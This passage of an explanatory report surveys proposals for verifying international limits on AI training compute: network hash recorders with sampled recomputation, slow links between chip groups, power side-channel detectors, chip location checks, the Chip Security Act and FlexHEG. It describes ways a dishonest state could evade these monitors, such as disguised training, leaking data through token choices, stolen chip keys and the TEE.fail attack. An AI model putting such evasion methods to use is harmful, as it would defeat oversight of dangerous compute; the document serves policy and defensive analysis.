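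1. The prover declares what each group of chips is doing, such as training a model with certain code and data, or answering customers' questions. It keeps the detailed records itself.
2. Devices on the network cables hash the data entering and leaving the cluster. The verifier receives the hashes and notes the time of each. If the prover later alters its records, they will no longer match.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, after the work has finished.
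4. The prover sends the original data behind those hashes to a machine that both sides trust. The machine hashes the data again to confirm that nothing has changed.
5. The machine repeats the work. For training, it starts from one saved version of the model and checks that it arrives at the next. For inference, it gives the declared model the same question and compares the answers.
6. The machine reports whether the work matched and whether it followed the rules, and nothing else leaves the room.

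Baker and colleagues suggest a way for two rivals to trust the same machine. The verifier would supply the chips and run them in an inner room, so it could trust the results. The prover would control the outer room, block radio signals and search people on their way out, so it could trust that its secrets stayed inside. They still list building such a machine as an open problem.

Repeating honest work may not give exactly the same result, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The machine then has to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. This problem may be shrinking, at least for inference. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical answers every time, apparently with little loss of speed.

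### How many samples are enough

If a share p of the declared segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a given number of checks, this chance depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so the work stays manageable. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for a month and the prover divides the work into 72,000 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each. Repeating 300 of them takes about 0.4% of the original computing, and a trusted machine with 1,000 chips could finish in less than two weeks.

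However, 1% of that data centre is 1,000 chips, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. A cheat could also spread the same run over a year, using only 0.08% of the chips' time. The verifier would then need about 3,800 samples, only slightly more than 300 a month, to have a 95% chance of detecting the run. But the verifier might not find the first false segment until late in the year.

The formula assumes that the machine always detects a false segment. If it detected only half of them, the verifier would need 600 samples instead of 300. False alarms could be worse for a treaty. If one accurately declared segment in 1,000 failed because of rounding, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. With a round of 300 checks each month, the United States and China would have about three groundless disputes a year over each large data centre.

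### Making false work look true

Baker and colleagues describe several ways a dishonest prover could write records that pass when the machine repeats the declared work. The declared "training" code might only overwrite the model's weights with finished numbers hidden in the data, so repeating it would give the declared result every time. The prover could also join records from different runs, so that they were false only at the joins, where a random sample would seldom land. Or it could declare the same work twice to account for hours the chips spent on something else.

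Two checks offer a partial defence. If both sides can confirm that the starting weights and the order of the data are random, the prover can't plan a sequence that leads to a chosen result. A model also tends to remember the data it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each saved version remembers the data the prover says it was just trained on. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these checks. Random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now a common way to train models to reason.

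The verifier also has to account for nearly all of the chips' time, which is harder than adding up the declared work, because unexplained hours could hide an undeclared training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could be innocent, because chips often recompute intermediate results to save memory. But they amount to five times the ceiling in the draft treaty, of which Scher was later the lead author.

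### Six layers, most of which need cooperation

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. It must confirm that the declared work really happened, that this work followed the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that no large cluster went undeclared. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest part. They then describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover the whole job:

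- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record network traffic
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, combined with repeated computation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Governments could start soonest with the layers that rely on people. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a large project has many potential informants. A secret government project would employ fewer people and vet them more carefully, and staff numbers will fall further as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to evade the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

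The layers are supposed to back each other up if one fails. This works well against a trick with a chip or a sensor, but much less well against a ministry that refuses access, because the network recorders, sensors and interviews would all fail together. Intelligence agencies and some whistleblowers could continue without permission, but the verifier would then be relying on methods that reveal little about software.

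Network recording cannot yet capture the most revealing data, which pass between individual chips at around a terabyte per second. Chipmakers would have to redesign the connections between chips before anyone could tap them. Data passing between servers flow at roughly a tenth of that rate and reveal less. Even at that rate, one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record only samples of the traffic. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared code.

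### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart favour a method that does not involve looking at the code. The operator would arrange its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the network equipment and leave cameras to make sure nobody rewired it.

The method works because training needs much faster links than answering questions in text. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and each token takes up 200 bytes once the software has packaged it, a group of 128 chips sends out about 51 megabytes per second. To train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups in the usual way, each group would have to share about 200 gigabytes of updates every few seconds. At 51 megabytes per second, one exchange would take more than an hour.

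A group can still train a model by itself. On the assumptions used for the earlier tables, 128 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days and 10^25 in a little over six years. Limiting groups to this size would therefore enforce a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP quite well, but the draft treaty's ceiling would require smaller groups. Slow links would also hinder permitted services that handle images or video.

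The more serious threat is training that needs less communication. Researchers are developing ways for distant groups of chips to exchange updates only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart accept that such advances could make the limits useless. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for this by assuming that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is right, slow links would delay a forbidden training run but not prevent it.

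### A recorder that neither side has to trust

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a Secure Gateway Device. It sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world, and every cable in or out passes through it. The device hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the contents.

Two rivals would struggle to agree on a processor for this job, because either might have hidden something in it when it was designed or made. The design therefore lets each side bring its own. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The prover can recompute every hash sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else went with it. The verifier can likewise check that the prover's equipment passed on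 the hashes unchanged.

A dishonest prover might still smuggle out results in the details of ordinary traffic, such as the gaps between packets or the choice of a connection number. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites such numbers with random ones. Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

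Storage would be affordable. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 100,000 chips answer users' questions at full speed all year, and the prover has to keep 1,260 petabytes of records. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing larger blocks of traffic would greatly reduce the number of hashes the verifier has to store, but a single hash for a whole month would force the trusted machine to repeat a month of work. Very small blocks could reveal the prover's traffic. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and recover the text by matching those hashes to the stored ones.

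Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second. Their example data centre would send out roughly 8,000 times as much traffic. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have already built most of the parts, including equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second. The designers estimate that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

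The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A model often has several good choices for the next word, and a cheat can encode information in the choice. Even after rerunning the work to check it, about 0.1 bits per token could get through. Across 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days. Software that always gives identical answers would close most of this leak.

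Under this design, others would have to repeat the work, judge whether it was legal, guard the building against hidden radios and find undeclared sites. Enforcing a limit on training poses a more basic problem. The device monitors the building's outside connections and is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving, but a training run that stays inside need not produce any unusual traffic. To detect one, inspectors would have to notice that the declared work didn't account for all the chips' time. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on recorders for the cables inside the cluster.

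### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart gave these estimates in November 2024:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of what chips are doing | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Accounting for the chips' total work | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating part of the work on a trusted machine | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
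| Secure processors beside or inside chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Two of those years have passed, and the gateway is still a simulation. The estimates may have been based on more effort than anyone has made. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors of this kind, enough to buy about 120 H100s at their launch price. They also count between $2 million and $10 million expected from a further round announced in 2025.

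Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify many agreements on AI, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They expect detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain very hard to verify, but think research and policy in the next few years could make more agreements possible. In their view, nobody can verify rules on computing in data centres today, but governments could after five years of serious effort. The work would include installing special recording hardware in data centres and creating a data centre that both sides had verified.

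Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. They think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors could make up for missing technology with more access, for example by reading the code. They differ from Harack and colleagues mostly over what governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues look for methods that keep military secrets safe, while Scher and Thiergart assume leaders will be frightened enough to give some up. The optimistic view seems reasonable for commercial data centres, since a company's government can order it to cooperate, but armies and intelligence agencies would resist much harder.

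The two designs that use network recorders also differ on where to put them. Baker and colleagues doubt that devices far from the chips could verify much without other checks. Cankaya and colleagues start with recorders at the edge of the building because the equipment exists and both sides can watch it. Their design is easier to install, but it depends more on repeated computation and on guards.

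### At a classified data centre

Suppose a defence ministry uses 10,000 H100s at a secret site to analyse satellite images and intercepted messages, and a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A forbidden run would occupy all the chips for three days, or nearly 10% of their time in a month. The verifier would need only about 30 samples a month to have a 95% chance of finding part of the run. Needing so few samples helps because every one would contain military secrets.

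Inspectors would learn where the site is, how many chips it has and how its network is laid out. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, so a ministry might accept that much. The number of hashes would also show how much data the site is handling, and a sudden rise one night could warn a rival of an attack. The ministry could hide the rise by sending dummy data at quiet times, but it would have to store that data too.

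The images, messages, code and weights would stay secret as long as the trusted machine worked perfectly. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures this kind of information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The ministry would have to bring this information into a room full of a rival's computers, and it could not undo a leak. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the verifier might get enough access to detect cheating, but one undiscovered flaw in the machine would give it far more access than the ministry could safely allow.

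The ministry could hide forbidden work, too, by claiming that the chips doing it were idle. A military site may keep spare chips for a crisis, so the ministry could plausibly say that 40% of its chips were idle. Idle chips produce no traffic and no results to reproduce, so the verifier would need power readings or a switched-off rack to confirm the claim. A busy commercial site has fewer idle hours to explain. The ministry could also train a model and keep using it inside the building, where a recorder at the exit would capture little of the traffic.

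The designs only partly suit such a site. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI and that treaties may have to cover even their most secret work. They consider a shared data centre on neutral ground as one option, and they advise governments to keep AI equipment away from sensitive places where possible. A ministry could follow that advice for a new training centre, but probably not for chips already inside a command bunker. Baker and colleagues allow for the prover to be a government and include limits on military models among the rules a treaty might set. However, they warn that small models, which their methods may miss, are often enough for narrow military uses.

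Cankaya and colleagues based their calculations on a commercial chatbot service. A classified network may have fewer outside connections, which would make recording easier, and the device can hash encrypted traffic if the prover keeps the keys. But the verifier also has to be sure that no data leaves by another route, so the ministry would have to accept close physical monitoring of the whole building. Shavit's older scheme might be less intrusive here, since chips with no outside connection could store their own hashes and inspectors could examine them elsewhere. The ministry would still have to trust the chipmaker's software.

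Slow links may be the easiest method for a ministry to accept, because nobody has to see its data or code. A group of 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave undeclared, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The ministry could still analyse text, but large models that need faster connections would run badly or not at all. However, inspectors from the rival state would still have to walk through the hall, trace the cables and install cameras.

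## Detecting training from power use and other physical signals

Every operation a chip performs uses electricity, so a meter on the supply cable can reveal something about the work without reading any data, code or weights. Engineers call such a physical trace of computation a side channel. A defence ministry might accept a meter more readily than having its network traffic recorded and its computations repeated. A verifier that owns the meter also doesn't have to rely on the operator's chips or software for its readings.

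How much a meter reveals depends on how often it takes readings and how close it is to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure, its weights and even users' text. A meter that takes a few readings a second for a whole building reveals far less than a fast probe on one chip, but it would still show a rival when the site was busy.

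### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. About once a second, they compute, exchange results, wait for the slowest chip and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which power drops by about 30% during each exchange. The chips' power use rises and falls together, so the swing shows up in the power use of the whole site and is large enough that grid operators treat it as an engineering problem.

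During inference, the workload depends on when users send requests. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so power use rises and falls irregularly.

A single chip also behaves differently during training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, because the chip must also work out how each weight should change. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the next step, when the chip changes the weights, is the easiest to recognise because it appears as a brief dip in the current.

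### Experiments on real chips

In 2026, researchers published four experiments on detecting training. Three, by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*), used real chips, but never more than eight at a time. The fourth, by Kimpson and two colleagues, simulated a data centre.

| Experiment | Equipment | Sample | Undisguised or simply hidden training caught | False alarms |
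|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Nine models of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips at once | 1,404 runs, 117 chip-hours | 98.9% | About 3% of 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and other work | Part of the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulated data centre | 200 five-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% | 1% of five-minute windows |
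| Kimpson, November | One H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | 188 of 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second, without attaching anything to the chips. They ran training as well as chatbots, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A detector learned from labelled examples to recognise training, and it also worked on chip models that weren't in those examples. The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training across several chips, even when the disguise was new to it. Against the hardest disguises, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, it caught between 43% and 87%.

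These results assume the readings are genuine. The operator's own software passes them on, so a government that wanted to cheat could send false ones. To prevent this, chips would need a tamper-resistant mechanism to sign and report their readings, which nobody has yet built.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 and taking ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector reached 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. It detected at least 99% of training under three disguises that were new to it, and between 48% and 88% under a fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind. In the examples they timed, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

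Their inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. The detector also transferred poorly when Kimpson tried two published versions of it on new recordings from the same model of chip. One version classed every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. An inspector could not have known in advance which result to expect.

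Kimpson's own monitor uses an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. It learns what the operator's permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. In the test, the chip served a small language model with 168 million weights, interrupted by hidden training episodes that lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

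The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence that false alarms are rare when the chip is in use, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour. There were no false alarms while it served the model, but over such a short period the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

The monitor also depends entirely on its sample recordings of permitted work. When the recordings left out a permitted task, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip did that task, which an inspector would notice. But if the recordings included training, the monitor could miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to be present when the operator made the recordings. They would also need several sessions, because samples from a single day led to false alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. An intelligence agency would have to demonstrate every kind of job it ran in front of a rival's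 inspectors, and probably invite them back whenever it installed new software.

### Finding the cycle in a site's power use

The October study is the only one of the four that deals with a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where a faint tone can also drift in pitch. It works like this:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, measure how strongly the power swings at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
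2. Look for a strong swing that continues from piece to piece. Its frequency may drift, because real training speeds up and slows down, but every jump lowers the score.
3. Compare the score with those of 5,000 five-minute windows in which the site does only its declared work. The share that score at least as high is p.
4. Convert p into a weight of evidence, 1/(2√p), and multiply together the weights from successive windows.
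5. Raise an alarm if the product passes 1,000.

A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and a weight of 0.7, so honest work lowers the product. A window with a p of 0.01 has a weight of 5, and five such windows in a row bring the product to 3,125. If false signals in different windows are independent, an honest site has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, however long the test runs. A rule that flagged the top 1% of honest windows would cause about three false alarms a day at every site.

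The researchers compared two groups of simulated sites, one that was serving users and one that had replaced this work with a large training run. Two meter readings a second were enough, but detection fell to about a third when each reading averaged the power over a full second.

Most of the eight disguises tested made little difference. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs disguised this way within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the test continued. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

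In a small experiment on a real chip, the best method of disguising training also required 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. If that held for large models, 1,000 H100s would need about 56 days instead of 29 to match an ordinary training run of 10^24 FLOP, which would give inspectors more time to detect it.

The main weakness is that the power readings came from a model. The part that simulates training is based on published measurements, but the researchers wrote the part that simulates inference themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. The hidden run also always used at least a fifth of the site's AI power. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run on 1,000 of them would use about 1% of that power, and nobody has shown that a meter for the whole site could detect it.

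### One false accusation a day

Even a very low error rate adds up when inspectors watch many sites. If they test 1,000 honest data centres every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they should expect

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false accusation a day

or 365 a year. If one site a year really did start a forbidden run, and the test caught it, inspectors would have one real case among 366.

Repeating the test the next day may not expose a false alarm, because a power controller or a regular batch of work that looks like training one day will probably look like it the next. A second test would help if the errors were random, since two false alarms in a row would then happen about once in three years across all 1,000 sites.

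Inspectors could instead run the October test continuously, without restarting it each day. The one-in-1,000 limit would then apply to the whole period, and 1,000 honest sites would produce about one false accusation in total. But the evidence product shrinks with each day of honest work. After a month of it, even the strongest possible evidence would typically take at least 39 hours to set off the alarm. That delay matters because a cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

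### Why energy use doesn't give a FLOP count

A treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP would still allow smaller runs, which can show the same rhythm in their power use. To prove a breach, a verifier would need to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use sets only a weak limit on hidden computing.

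The energy used by an operation varies with the numbers involved and the chip's settings, which the operator controls. If declared work could honestly have used more energy than it did, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while hidden ones could use as little as 0.51. The 1.09-picojoule difference is enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared one, but the chip also needs time to perform them. Given both limits, the researchers calculated that a meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.

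That is a worst case, and perhaps no real operator could reach it. In an actual test, though, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy within the range for honest use.

The limit on the hidden share fell sharply, to 0.059, if the verifier could repeat the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, and if the hidden work resembled one of two AI examples the researchers had measured. No method of reading the clock from outside is ready for use, and no one has extended the calculation to a whole data centre. Even if 0.059 applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden share could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

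### What an alarm would justify

An alarm from one of these detectors would be a good reason to inspect a site, but it wouldn't prove a breach. The meter in the October study detects a regular cycle, which bulk data processing or a chip's power controller can also produce. Kimpson's monitor detects undeclared work of any kind. Its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI tasks, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every change to the model.

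Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier start by asking for clarification, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. Even investigating could be difficult at a government's own site. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection after an alarm at one of their own sites.

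A power reading that shows no sign of training is even weaker evidence that a site is complying. A few researchers designed the disguises in these experiments, and a state could put far more effort into hiding training. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI working for the other side. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the grid could also remove the training cycle from the meter's readings, unless the verifier moved the meter closer to the chips. Scher and colleagues expect power and heat measurements to provide only "some clues", and think reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, mechanisms in the chips and inspectors on site.

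### Who would install the meter

The October study assumes that the verifier chooses, installs and owns the meter. At a military site, a rival's engineers would have to connect that meter to the building's power supply. The ministry would worry that the meter could be used to spy on the site or sabotage it, and the verifier would worry that hidden cables or generators bypassed the meter.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, published design. The ministry could scan the devices and take a random sample apart, and tamper-evident cases would let the verifier detect tampering. Inspectors would read the records on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does, so the meter wouldn't need an outside connection. This would protect the ministry's secrets but delay detection. Kimpson's monitor reacts within seconds, but inspectors who came once a month might learn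 of a three-day training run weeks after it ended.

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole site, but their readings would include cooling and other equipment. A meter for each chip would be more precise, but it could mean redesigning servers and making millions of devices, and a rival's inspectors would need access to the racks. A ministry would probably insist on a meter outside the building, and so far the only evidence that such a meter could detect hidden training comes from simulations.

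## Chips that enforce a limit themselves

A power meter can flag a possible violation, but someone still has to act on it. Engineers could instead build the check into the chip, using what researchers call a hardware-enabled mechanism. The simplest version reports the chip's location. A more ambitious version produces a signed record, or attestation, of what the chip has run. The most ambitious version blocks work that breaks a rule. A powerful state can veto an inspection or ignore its findings, but neither its army nor its companies can use a chip that has stopped working.

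### Timing a reply

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the true distance is probably under 1,000 km. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

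If a chip said to be in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is harder for a chip said to be in South Korea, because the Chinese coast is only about 400 km from Seoul. A server in Seoul would need a reply in under 2.7 milliseconds.

All this assumes the key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the key the main security problem, because a smuggler could put it in a small computer near the server and use the real chip anywhere. A chip can also stop replying. A government could hide some of its chips and say they had broken or been lost, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

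Location checks are much closer to use than anything else in this section. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. In 2025, sources told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. But a state hiding chips would attack the tracking system, which Google has no reason to do.

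### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of location check by law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had added the Chip Security Act to its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the act had been in Congress since May 2025 and a House committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China.

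The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies send to a foreign country or transfer within one, according to a June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). It would not cover chips that stay in the United States so, like the export licences it supports, it would not apply to an American agency's data centres at home.

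The mechanism need not be in the chip, despite its name. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements and signals from the chip as alternatives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose "periodic" audits, which give an owner time to move incriminating equipment if the dates are predictable. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, was reading the version the committee passed in March. Under that text, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, and it could decide not to.

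The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says trade groups want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect, which would be impossible without deploying it first. The industry's doubts look weak when the concern is ordinary smuggling, but stronger when it is a government with a good laboratory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft didn't specify how Commerce would verify locations if someone broke the chip's protected area, or what would happen to users who faked the signals.

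Cost is unlikely to stop location verification. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government itself would spend about $12 million through 2031. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained, so even a modest automatic check would help the agency.

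The act would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks such records could help verify a treaty later. Washington would learn a good deal from them about chips in other countries, but China would learn nothing about chips in America.

### Beijing's questions about the H20

China had already objected to the idea. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said that, according to US experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

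Nvidia denied it. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such feature. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in 1993, for which it would have held spare keys. Researchers soon found flaws in the design, and the government abandoned it.

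Beijing's suspicion was plausible, although it also had other reasons to make trouble for the H20, since it wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Nvidia said the chips had no tracking, but eight days before the summons, the White House had published an AI Action Plan telling Commerce to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features". Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) later quoted those words when it urged Commerce to try the features in Malaysia.

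Customers who can't examine the chip's design have to take Nvidia's denial on trust. A treaty that relied on mechanisms in American chips would have the same problem, with much more at stake than sales of the H20.

### A second processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism, called FlexHEG, that rival states could examine for themselves. It has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that go in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor's design and software would be open source, so anyone could study them.

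If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys, so the owner can't use the damaged device to sign false reports. The circuit could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

To prove that a training run stayed under 10^24 FLOP, the processors would issue signed receipts:

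1. Training starts from random weights, with the count at zero.
2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip contributes and attaches a receipt to the result.
3. The next processor checks the receipt and adds its own chip's operations.
4. A final receipt says only that the total was below 10^24. The exact figure, the data and the code stay private.

To prove that no forbidden run took place, the operator would still have to account for all the chips' time. FlexHEG could make this easier than recorders outside the chip, because its processor could certify that a chip was idle. The method's designers acknowledge that an operator could still do part of the work on unmonitored chips and bring in the results as "training data", with no receipt for the computing that produced them.

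The same processor could check its location while revealing less. It could measure its distance from a server and report only that it is in a permitted country.

Chipmakers already sell some of the technology FlexHEG needs. "Confidential computing", a feature of recent Nvidia chips, encrypts data while the chip works on it and can attest to which software the chip is running. Researchers have used features like this to test an AI model without its owner seeing the test or the tester seeing the model. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include any large training run, but the company had suggested that its next generation would.

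Existing products are not built to withstand attacks by their owners. In October 2025, academics described an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, the researchers could also fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. A sealed enclosure is meant to prevent this kind of physical access, but an intelligence agency would have far more money to spend on defeating it.

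In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But five months later, Petrie and colleagues expected a high standard of physical security to take several years, and suggested starting with locks, seals, cameras and a modified network card for each server. At the end of 2026, developers can still demonstrate mostly location checks and confidential computing, which are far from a chip that could hold a government to a training cap.

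### Who signs the updates

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reached 10^24 FLOP. The rules would be software and would need updating as AI changed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a processor might block its chip unless it installed an update every three months or so. It would accept only updates with the right digital signatures, which for a treaty could be those of all its members or a large majority.

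No government could then exempt its own chips from the rules unilaterally. The United States could pass a law letting the president refuse chemical weapons inspectors, but it couldn't change the chips' rules by law, because the change would also need China's signature. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same project, suggests that weaker states might come to trust a stronger one's promises for this reason.

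*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also explains how this could go badly wrong. Suppose a state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. If every update needs its signature, it can refuse to sign the repair, leaving its rivals' chips bound by the limit while its own are not. The paper acknowledges that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

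It therefore leans towards chips that only report. A government could break the limit, but its rivals would notice the missing or damning receipts and could respond at once, because nothing would be holding back their own chips. That is much like New START, and it depends on leaders who prefer the treaty to a race. The paper models this choice, and a stripped-down version shows what matters. Let the existing balance of power be worth 1, winning the race v, and both losing and catastrophe 0. If the first to cheat has a chance p of winning, and the race has a chance c of ending in catastrophe, cheating doesn't pay when

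(1 − c) × p × v < 1

If leaders have a 75% chance of winning and value a win at 1.5 times the present balance, the chance of catastrophe, c, has to be above about 11%, close to the paper's own figure of 10%. If they value a win at three times the present balance, c has to exceed 56%. Governments that see AI as a route to lasting dominance would probably value winning that highly, and better chips wouldn't change their minds.

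### One signature for every chip

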